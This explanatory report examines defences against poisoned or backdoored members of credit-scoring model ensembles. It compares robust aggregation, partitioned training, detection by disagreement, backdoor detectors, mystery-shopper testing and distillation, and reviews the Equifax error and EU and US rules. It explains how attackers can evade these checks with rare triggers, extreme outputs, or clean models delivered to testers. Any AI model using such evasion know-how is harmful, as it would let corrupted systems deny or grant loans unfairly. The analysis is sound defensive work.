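Suppose one grader in ten fails on 10% of answers. Its error is then multiplied by 0.1 / 10 = 0.01, so false scores 500 points too high shift the average by 5 points. With a hundred graders, the attacker needs false scores 5,000 points too high to cause the same shift. Adding graders therefore doesn't cap the error, because the attacker can always choose larger false scores. Like the mean's breakdown point, this result applies only to unbounded outputs such as log-odds.

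Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the members' outputs. When each member outputs a single number, this is the ordinary median, so a lender that combines only default probabilities would gain nothing over using the ordinary median. The two differ when each member outputs several numbers, such as the probability of default and the share of the loan the lender would lose in a default.

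Suppose three members each rate two kinds of risk from 0 to 5, and the right answer is 2.5 for both. The two uncorrupted members output (2.4, 2.4) and (2.6, 2.6), and the corrupted one outputs (0, 5).

| Combining rule | Result | Distance from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (1.67, 3.33) | 1.18 |
| Median of each rating separately | (2.40, 2.60) | 0.14 |
| Geometric median | (2.44, 2.56) | 0.08 |

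No simple formula gives the geometric median, so a computer approximates it in steps. It starts from the average, weights each output by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeats. In the example, the corrupted output is 2.36 from the average and each honest output is 1.19 from it, so the corrupted output gets about half the weight of each honest one. The first step moves the estimate from (1.67, 3.33) to (2.00, 3.00). The whole calculation takes microseconds.

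The method comes with a guarantee. If at most a share α of the outputs are false, and all the others lie within a distance r of the right answer, the geometric median is no further away than

r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

The limit is 1.03r with one corrupted member in five and 1.34r with two. It grows without bound as α approaches one half.

### Results with up to half the scores corrupted

The experiments used 13 open models with 4 to 675 billion parameters to grade answers from three public collections with reference scores. The researchers formed four panels of three models each and replaced up to 50% of the individual scores with false ones. They chose these scores at random for each grader and answer, so the test differs from an attack on one fixed member. At a replacement rate of 30%, at least two of the three scores are false for 22% of answers, and at 50% for half the answers. The median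 is unreliable in those cases, which cannot occur when only one of the three members is corrupted.

On one collection, with ratings from 0 to 4, the researchers set 30% of the scores to random combinations of the lowest and highest ratings. A panel with 38 billion parameters in total had a typical error (root mean square) of about 1.45 when its scores were averaged and 1.18 when they were combined with the geometric median. A single model with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55. But 30% of that model's scores were also false, and no other graders could correct them, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well small models grade.

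Averaging and the geometric median differed most when the false scores were far outside the scale of 0 to 4. At a corruption rate of 40%, the error was about 4,951 with averaging and 9.2 with the geometric median. An error of 9.2 still makes the results useless on this scale, and a simple range check would have caught most of these false scores. When the false scores were all zeros or mirror images of the true ones, the errors of the two methods differed by at most 0.3.

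Without any corruption, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%, and by 0.9% in the median case. In another control, the researchers replaced some scores with the true score plus random noise. Averaging then did slightly better than the medians, as it had against the accidental errors in Kittler and colleagues' experiments. All the methods became more accurate as the share of noisy scores rose, so the noisy scores must have been more accurate than the graders' own. The control confirms that the geometric median helps against systematic errors but not against ordinary imprecision.

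Outvoting works equally well against rare triggers, because it treats each application separately and doesn't rely on detecting a pattern. The false scores in these tests followed fixed patterns, but an attacker who knows the combining rule could introduce smaller errors by keeping false scores within the range of the honest outputs. Acharya and colleagues prove that no combining rule can eliminate this kind of error, which grows as the honest members become less precise and as the share of false outputs rises.

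### Training members on separate data

Outvoting fails when poisoned data corrupt most of the members. The certified methods described earlier address this by training each member on its own part of the data, but their experiments used images and networks of linked items. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, tested the idea on tabular data, though not on loans. They divided the training records among 3 to 21 random forests, which then voted. The attacker flipped the labels of randomly chosen records and did not adapt to the defence.

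| Data set | One forest: clean labels | One forest: 35% flipped | 3 forests: clean labels | 3 forests: 35% flipped | 21 forests: clean labels | 21 forests: 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 94.9% | 77.5% | 93.4% | 83.8% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Android malware | 98.8% | 76.3% | 98.5% | 84.0% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Musk molecules | 91.9% | 69.5% | 91.1% | 75.7% | 88.2% | 81.4% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 69.9% | 52.3% | 68.8% | 58.6% | 67.6% | 58.3% |

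The attack barely reduced the accuracy of 21 forests on the spam and malware data. With clean labels, though, they were less accurate than a single forest, by nearly five points on the spam data. When the attacker flipped only 10% of the labels, three forests did better than 21 on all four data sets. The defence worked worst on the eye disease data, which had only 864 training records and was hard to predict even with clean labels. Loan default is also hard to predict, although lenders usually have more records.

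The gains probably came from the vote cancelling the forests' errors, not from isolating the poisoned records. Random flipping puts about 35% false labels into every part of the data, so every forest is equally poisoned, but each probably memorised different false labels and so made different errors. If an attacker flipped labels in a consistent pattern, the errors would not cancel. The researchers also altered feature values instead of labels, which lowered a single forest's accuracy by only about 0.4 points on average. They left backdoors to future work.

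Three forests took 2.3 seconds to train on the malware data, compared with 3.2 seconds for one large forest, because they trained in parallel. Memory use rose from about 1 GB to as much as 3.75 GB.

In a later study, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, distribute the records by risk. They check each record for three warning signs:

- It lies close to the boundary between the classes.
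- Its distances from neighbouring records with the same label and with the opposite label look suspicious.
- Its distances from the centres of the two classes look suspicious.

In the most successful version, the records with the most warning signs all go to one member, and the others share the rest. Poisoned records would normally reach every member, but this method is meant to concentrate them in one, so that the others can outvote it.

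The researchers flipped the labels of 2% to 11% of the training records to make the models miss spam. A single model caught 80.4% of the spam on average. Distributing the records among the ensemble's members by a hash raised this by 1.4 percentage points, and distributing them by risk raised it by 2.0. When at least 6% of the labels were flipped, the risk-based method raised the detection rate by 4.7 points. With 5% or fewer, the risk-based versions did slightly worse on average than a single model. One version, which sent every record with any warning sign to the same member, lowered the detection rate by 47 points.

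These modest gains depended on favourable conditions. The researchers set the thresholds for the warning signs separately for each attack, which a lender could not do without knowing the attack in advance. The attacker also did not know about the defence and did not try to avoid the warning signs. The method took about 6.2 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds to train a single model, but the extra time would be negligible for a lender.

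On the musk data, the method failed even when the researchers identified exactly which records were poisoned. It detected 72.2% of the musk molecules, compared with 79.3% for a single poisoned model. The poisoned records were concentrated in particular regions of the data, and moving them left some members with few examples from those regions. The data set was also small, so any division harmed performance.

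### Finding a member by its disagreements

A member that often disagrees with the others may be faulty. In *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference*, Shicht and Cassuto (2025) base three detectors on this idea, for ensembles that vote on yes-or-no questions. They assume that one unknown member's outputs are flipped at random with probability ε.

The simplest detector compares each member with the majority of the others over a batch of cases, and flags the member that disagrees most often. Another starts from how often each pair of members normally agrees, and flags the member whose agreement with the others has fallen most. Both always flag a member, even if none is corrupted. The third calculates how unlikely each member's behaviour would be if it were working normally, and flags a member only if that unlikelihood exceeds a chosen threshold.

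One test used four neural networks that distinguished even from odd handwritten digits, on batches of 100 to 300 images. The simplest detector worked well when flips were frequent. Excluding the network it flagged then gave almost the same accuracy as always excluding the corrupted one.

A backdoor with a rare trigger is far harder to find this way. If two members normally agree with probability p, and one of them starts flipping its outputs with probability ε, they agree with probability

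p + ε(1 − 2p)

Two independent members that are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of applications. If one flips 30% of its outputs, agreement falls to 57.2%, a drop of three standard deviations after about 170 applications. If a trigger flips one output in a thousand, agreement falls only to 67.96%, and the lender would need about 15 million applications to detect the change at the same threshold from one pair of members. Comparing several pairs would reduce this number, but probably not enough to help most lenders.

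The detectors that use normal agreement rates also need a period when no member was corrupted. If a vendor delivers a model that is corrupted from the start, its behaviour becomes part of the norm. Shicht and Cassuto did not test an attacker who tries to avoid detection. Such an attacker could make the member accurate on every application that lacks the trigger, as a well-made backdoor already does.

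### When the dissenting member is right

Removing the member that disagrees most can do more harm than the attack. Suppose four members of an ensemble have little information about group B, so each approves only half of B's good borrowers, independently of the others. A fifth member also uses rent payments and approves 90% of these borrowers. When all five vote, 65% of B's good borrowers get a loan.

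Suppose also that these borrowers submit 5% of applications, and that on the rest each member disagrees with the majority of the other members 10% of the time. One of the four weaker members has a backdoor that flips one output in a thousand.

| Member | Disagreement on B's good borrowers | Overall disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Uses rent payments | 65% | 12.75% |
| Honest, without rent payments | 50% | 12.00% |
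| Has the backdoor | about 50% | 12.08% |

Over tens of thousands of applications, the simplest detector would almost certainly flag the member that is best at judging group B. If the lender removes that member, the corrupted one stays in the ensemble and its vote counts for more. If the lender also treats ties as refusals, the approval rate for good borrowers in group B falls from 65% to 31%.

This happens because disagreement with the majority is evidence of error only where the majority is usually right. If most members were trained on data with few people from B, they can be wrong about the same people. An uncorrupted member with better information then looks corrupted. The filter that clusters language models' answers and discards the smaller cluster has the same weakness.

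Less drastic methods can also suppress correct information. The geometric median keeps every member but gives less weight to outputs far from the rest, so a lone correct assessment has less influence. The risk-based method acts on training records. Suppose people in B often repay even though their records resemble those of defaulters elsewhere. Their genuine records will look suspicious, and the method may send them all to one member. The other members would then outvote that member's correct conclusions.

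Before removing a member, a lender could compare its disagreements with the others separately for each group and check whether the disputed loans were repaid. If the member was right about people whom the others voted to refuse, most of those people will have repaid. People who got loans through a backdoor are more likely to default. This check works only for loans that the lender granted, and it can take months or years.

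### Testing models for backdoors

Other detectors examine the models themselves. *DOBEL* (2025) presents one designed for ensembles. It uses purpose-built test ensembles and measures the size of feature vectors (lists of numbers that represent the data), without needing access to sensitive training data. In experiments, it identified backdoored ensembles with 98.9% accuracy and took 0.024 milliseconds to check an ensemble of 50 models.

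Even so, slightly more than half of the detector's alarms would be false if one ensemble in a hundred had a backdoor and the detector erred at the same rate on clean and backdoored ensembles. The method particularly targets triggers that attackers embed in training data, which can affect many members at once. A high detection rate for such ensembles does not show that the method would find a single corrupted member among 50. The published abstract mentions neither credit data nor an attacker who knew about the detector.

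In TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, teams of researchers built backdoor detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models kept secret from the teams. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast and needs no inputs, but it works best on small models and when the defender has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input pattern that changes the output. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew larger.

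Detectors often failed when researchers moved them from one kind of data to another, such as from images to text, and adapting them took significant work. The programme's tests covered images, text, computer security and models that learn by trial and error. A lender therefore cannot assume that a detector that did well in these areas would work on a credit model, especially one built from boosted trees, which have no network weights to analyse.

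The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops without an attacker when it learns a false shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that a vendor was dishonest, but the lender has reason to fix the weakness either way.

Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. A lender with an ensemble may therefore do better to drop a suspicious member than to repair it. The researchers recommend combining safeguards, including checks on where models and data come from, input filtering, and continuous monitoring.

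### Ordering a model as a mystery shopper

An authority can also test a provider instead of a finished product. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) imagine a consumer protection agency that orders a model as an ordinary customer would. The agency supplies the training data, the provider trains the model with its own tools, and the agency then checks for a backdoor by measuring distances between models.

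The test targets semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a natural feature of the input. Sun, Sun and colleagues, in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, give the example of an attacker who labels green cars as frogs in the training data. This backdoor works on unaltered images, and accuracy hardly changes because green cars are rare. In lending, the trigger would be a rare but genuine combination of details, such as an unusual job in a particular town.

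Mystery shopping works better than counting disagreements when the trigger is rare, because the agency examines the model directly and doesn't have to wait for triggered applications. Berta and colleagues also tested a provider that adapts its attack to avoid detection, which most of the other studies in this section did not do. But mystery shopping only works if the provider treats the agency like any other customer. A provider that recognises the order can deliver a clean model, and one that plants backdoors only for certain banks may never plant one for the agency. A lender could reduce this risk by testing the model it intends to use, although the cryptographic backdoors described earlier could still escape the test.

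### Training a replacement from suspect models

A lender might not need to know which model is corrupted if it can train a clean one from all of them. *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation* (Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh, 2025) tested this with seven corrupted image classifiers from simulated providers. Each provider poisoned 1% of its training data with its own trigger, and all seven triggers were meant to produce the same predicted class.

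The method uses knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of others. The researchers averaged the seven models' raw outputs on a small set of clean images. They trained a new model to match these averages and the true labels, then trained a smaller student model to imitate the new one. Because the clean images contain no triggers, the new model is never trained on the seven models' responses to triggers.

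| Method | MNIST: accuracy | MNIST: attack success rate | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on clean data only | 99.4% | 0.0% | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| Average of the seven models | 99.5% | 17.2% | 83.9% | 12.0% |
| Majority vote of the seven | 99.5% | 5.6% | 83.1% | 5.1% |
| Distilled model | 98.9% | 0.1% | 68.6% | 2.6% |
| Smaller student model | 98.9% | 0.1% | 66.8% | 5.4% |

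On MNIST, distillation practically eliminated the backdoors and lowered accuracy by about half a point. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate against the distilled model was 2.6%, no higher than against a clean model, but accuracy fell by almost 17 points. The smaller student was no safer on CIFAR-10 than a simple majority vote and was 16 points less accurate.

The rows for averaging and voting are also evidence about attacks on one member because, although all seven models were corrupted, the researchers tested one trigger at a time, and each trigger belonged to one model. Each model on its own gave the attacker's answer for 76% to 100% of images with its trigger. Majority voting reduced this to about 5%, while averaging let through two to three times as many attacks, which agrees with the earlier calculations for the two rules. The attacks that still succeeded probably did so because some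 models also responded to other models' triggers. For CIFAR-10, the researchers had deliberately made three of the triggers similar.

The clean set had 4,800 images for MNIST and 4,000 for CIFAR-10, in each case a tenth of the data available for training. The published comparison does not include a model trained on these images alone. Such a model would have no backdoor either, so it is unclear how much the seven suspect models contributed. A lender with several thousand trustworthy loans could check how well a model trained only on those loans performs before paying seven vendors.

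Heydari and colleagues tested only fixed patches and blended images, though they expect their results to hold for more adaptive attacks. Because the method averages raw outputs, which have no upper or lower limit, an attacker who knows about it could make the corrupted model give extreme outputs for one group of ordinary applicants. Those outputs could dominate the group's average, and the replacement would learn the bias, with only the true labels to counteract it. A trigger made of ordinary values, such as a common postcode, might also appear in the clean data and pass to the replacement.

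The replacement, a student model with 2.8 million parameters, takes much less compute to run than the seven original models, which have 57.4 million together. But a lender that relies on the student alone gives up the protection of voting.

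## What is known from lending systems in use

In an experiment, the researchers choose the combining rule and know which member is corrupted. Regulators' documents about working lenders describe the data and models behind credit decisions, but none of those cited here gives the rule for combining the models' outputs. It is unclear whether a typical lender's rule is closer to a majority vote, in which one corrupted member of five gets 18% of bad applications approved, or to an average of log-odds, in which that member can get almost any application approved.

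### What goes into a decision

In the United States, much of the information comes from credit bureaus, companies that collect records of debts and repayments and sell them to lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *Consent Order* (2025), which settled its case against the credit bureau Equifax, describes part of this process. Equifax holds data on most American adults. It calculates attributes from a person's file, such as whether the person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. It runs scoring models, including those of the company FICO, on these attributes and sells the scores. It also sells attributes to other companies, which use them to calculate their own scores.

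A lender can use a bureau score as a member of its ensemble in several ways. It may feed the score and the output of an in-house model into a trained combiner. Or it may refuse everyone below a minimum bureau score before running its own model, which makes the bureau score the first member of a cascade.

European banks seem to build most of their own credit models. Most of the 13 banks in the European Central Bank's 2025 workshops relied on in-house models for credit scoring and fraud detection, and used third-party models selectively (ECB, 2025). This is compatible with the British survey in which third parties supplied 39% of AI systems, because that figure covers every use of AI in finance. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong increase in European banks' uses of AI between 2023 and 2024, including for credit scoring.

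Building a model in-house removes the risk of a dishonest vendor, but the banks' models tend to run on cloud providers' servers. An intruder on those servers might be able to alter the stored parameters of several members at once. None of the banks' models kept learning after deployment, so a poisoned loan record has no effect until the bank next trains the model. People are still part of the process, but a loan officer who sees only the combined score is unlikely to notice that one member is corrupted.

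Fintech lenders depend more on their models than traditional banks do. According to Cometa's *FinTech and Traditional Banks*, traditional banks use scorecards, logistic regression and expert judgement, while fintech lenders use tree-based models, ensembles and neural networks. Fintech lenders decide within minutes, and people often see only the cases that the system refers to them.

Some models also use bank account data. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) explains how a model might summarise twelve months of transactions as average income, how much income varies, the number of overdrafts and the money left after essential spending. Using these data can help people without a credit history, but it also gives applicants more values they can change without lying, just as they could make the two rare purchases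 that triggered the backdoor in Ermilova and colleagues' experiments.

### The Equifax error of 2022

One faulty component at a credit bureau can affect many lenders. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated scores. The new code used a fixed date for attributes that depend on the current date, so the scoring models worked with wrong values. The error lasted 22 days, until 8 April.

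Equifax concluded that the error had lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points, and those of 139,000 people by at least 25. The CFPB found that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms as a result, but gave no count of refused loans.

On the earlier scale of 20 points per doubling of the odds, a fall of 25 points would reduce the odds of repayment from 20 to 1 to about 8.4 to 1, raising the probability of default from 4.8% to 10.6%. Commercial scores have their own scales, so the real effect may have been larger or smaller.

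If a lender averaged the log-odds of five members and the bureau score was one of them, a 25-point fall in that score would lower the combined score by only 5 points. However, Equifax also sold some of the incorrect attributes, so scores that other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too. If all five members had used these attributes and each had fallen by 25 points, the combined score would also have fallen by 25, and using a vote or a median would not have helped. A lender that buys scores from three companies may wrongly assume they are independent when all three depend on one bureau's data.

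Another coding error that March duplicated disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November, and while doing so it found 10,000 more, some from as early as January 2020. If a lender trained a model on such files in the meantime, the training data would have included the false entries, and cleaning the files afterwards would not have changed the model.

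The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) acted in January 2025, 33 months after Equifax had corrected the scores. It found that Equifax had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. It also found that running "test code" on a live scoring server was an unfair practice. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* lists a $15 million penalty, which also covers failures in handling consumers' complaints about their files.

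Equifax received about 765,000 disputes a month. In the vast majority, it accepted without review the answer of the company that had reported the disputed information. It also failed to audit or test the data of the vendor that supplied its bankruptcy records. The regulator was concerned with mistakes, but a company that poisoned the data by reporting false records on purpose would have faced the same weak checks.

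The scoring error is evidence of how far a fault at one supplier can spread and how long it can last. It is little evidence of how easily an outsider could cause such a fault, since Equifax's own staff had access to the server. The error was also much less selective than a backdoor. It affected people according to their attributes, without any trigger, and shifted so many scores that comparing average scores from week to week might have revealed it. The findings do not include how Equifax noticed the problem, so they do not show whether such monitoring worked.

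### Reports of real attacks

No regulator, bank or security company cited here describes an attacker poisoning or backdooring a credit model in use. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a successful attack could look like ordinary bad luck. If a lender grants 100,000 loans and 5% of borrowers default, it expects 5,000 defaults, and chance typically moves that number by about 70 either way. A fraud ring that used a trigger to obtain 50 loans and repaid none would be hard to notice in the total. Applicants refused because of a corrupted member are unlikely to learn which model was responsible.

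A lender that discovered a backdoor would have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it, and US examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential. Suppose, as an invented rate for illustration, that one such attack in twenty became public. The chance of having no public case would be 60% after ten attacks (0.95¹⁰) and 0.6% after a hundred. At that rate, the lack of reports would be strong evidence against hundreds of attacks but very weak evidence against a few.

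*Интеллекту тесно в банках* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, reports forecasts from two security companies. One expects AI systems to be a main or additional target in 5–7% of attacks on large lenders in 2026, and the other puts the share at 5–10% of attacks on banks' IT systems. The first company expects attackers to use mainly data poisoning and prompt injection (manipulating a model through the text of a request).

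These firms sell protection against such attacks, and the article gives no method for the estimates. The forecasts cover chatbots and voice assistants as well as credit models, so they cannot be used to estimate how many credit models are poisoned. According to the article, experts do not yet expect mass attacks on AI systems. An analyst at Positive Technologies, another security company, explains that these attacks take a lot of skill and time, while deceiving employees and using ordinary malware still work and are easier. This explanation is a better reason than the lack of reports to think that attacks on credit models are rare.

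### Bias without an attacker

A lender cannot conclude that it was attacked just because its decisions strongly disadvantage one group. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) studied 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. The study involved no attack, and the models did not receive sensitive attributes such as ethnicity.

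A logistic regression nevertheless had a disparate impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group that the study defined by ethnic and socioeconomic background. For example, if the lender approved 60% of the other applicants, it would approve about 40% of this group. Among people with a good outcome, the approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for this group than for the others.

The study found that more accurate models were more biased. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734. A neural network reached 0.792, but its disparate impact ratio was 0.58. Reweighing, which changes how much each training record counts, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing achieved a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765.

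In the earlier invented example, one member that refused everybody in group B lowered the ratio from 0.92 to 0.72. A lender under that attack would look fairer than this real lender's unattacked logistic regression. Switching between ordinary methods also changed the ratio more (from 0.58 to 0.85) than the attack did. If a vendor's new version lowered a lender's ratio from 0.67 to 0.58, the vendor could truthfully say that more accurate models sometimes do this.

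A sudden change in the ratio is more informative than a low ratio, especially if the lender runs the old and new versions of a member on the same applications. Even then, the comparison can show that the model changed but not what anyone intended. The study covers only one lender, and others may start from a better or worse ratio.

In a discussion paper, the French financial supervisor, the ACPR (2026), distinguishes disparity, bias and discrimination. It stresses that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, because identifying discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. It also notes that customer protection rules in finance often protect people by having lenders refuse them unsuitable products, while the EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on the risk of excluding them. An ensemble member that refuses too many people in one group could therefore be mistaken for a cautious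 one.

### Which duties apply to one member

The main rules differ in whether they concern individual models or the complete system.

| Rule | Binding | Single member | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | yes | measures against poisoned training data and pretrained components | risk management, documentation, conformity assessment, human oversight |
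| US Fair Credit Reporting Act, accuracy rule | yes | accuracy of a credit bureau's reports and scores | does not cover how a lender combines scores |
| US model risk guidance, 2026 | no | validation and monitoring of each model, including vendors' models | dependencies and data that models share |
| US third-party guidance, 2023 | no | checks on, and contracts with, each supplier | does not cover the combining rule |

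The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, the security measures must address manipulated training data (data poisoning), manipulated pretrained components (model poisoning) and inputs designed to cause errors. The duty applies to the whole system, but a lender could hardly fulfil it without examining individual members, since one poisoned member can corrupt the result.

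The wording fits some attacks better than others. A pretrained network that a lender trains further is clearly a pretrained component, but a finished model that the lender only queries is less clearly one. The Act's general security clause concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's outputs, which describes an intruder better than a vendor the lender has hired.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. A grace period covers some systems already on the market. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whereas the Commission had proposed tying them to the readiness of the supporting rules.

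According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), an organisation that develops or substantially modifies a scoring system is its provider, whose duties include risk management, data quality and a conformity assessment. An organisation that only uses the system is a deployer, whose duties include monitoring and human oversight. A bank that combines five models into its own ensemble would presumably be the provider of the ensemble, even if vendors built some of the members. A vendor whose model is itself a credit score would also be a provider, so the bank and the vendor could both have duties for the same member. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

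The members of an ensemble may not all be subject to the same rules. The European Central Bank has proposed that scoring by logistic regression should generally not count as high-risk, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. Such an exemption would cover a logistic regression that a bank used alone, but it would be unclear how the rules applied if the bank combined it with a boosted model.

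Since July 2026, the postponement regulation has also let providers and deployers process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lender can use this exception to calculate a disparate impact ratio for each member. It must delete the data after the check, so it would have to keep the ratios to notice later changes. ISACA, an association for IT governance professionals, urges banks to start testing now. It says correcting a bias takes months because the lender has to retrain the model and revise its data.

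On 17 April 2026 the US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends assessing both individual models and the combined risk that arises when models depend on each other or share data, methods or assumptions. This describes the Equifax problem well, but the guidance does not mention data poisoning, backdoors or attackers. Its main checks are validation, usually before a model's first use, and later comparisons of outputs with real outcomes. These checks can reveal a member that has become generally inaccurate, but they would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

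The guidance also may not cover every way of combining an ensemble's outputs. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so a trained combiner counts as a model but a plain average or a majority vote might not. A bank could therefore validate all five members carefully without examining how their outputs are combined, which determines how much damage one member can do.

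The guidance accepts that a bank may not receive the code, data or method behind a vendor's model. It still recommends that the bank learn how the model works and what data the vendor used, have someone validate it, and monitor its results. A bank that sees only outputs cannot detect the signature-based backdoor described earlier, however thoroughly it validates the model.

Banks are not required to follow this guidance. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if managing models poorly leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative or agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdraws that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

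According to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), separate guidance from 2023 covers supplier relationships from planning to termination and lists 17 points to consider in contract negotiations. Two of these points are useful against corrupted ensemble members. A right to audit could give a bank access to the vendor's training process, and terms on subcontracting could reveal that two vendors rely on the same pretrained network.

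In September 2026 the agencies proposed replacing this 2023 guidance with a more flexible version that gives more weight to each bank's own assessment of risk. They argued that banks had treated its detailed examples as checklists. The proposal is open for comment until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the 2023 guidance remains in place for now.

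More freedom to assess suppliers helps a bank only if it has a choice of suppliers. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies are also concerned about small banks' dependence on the few companies that run their core systems. A small bank may be unable to negotiate an audit with such a company, or to find a second supplier whose model could outvote the first.
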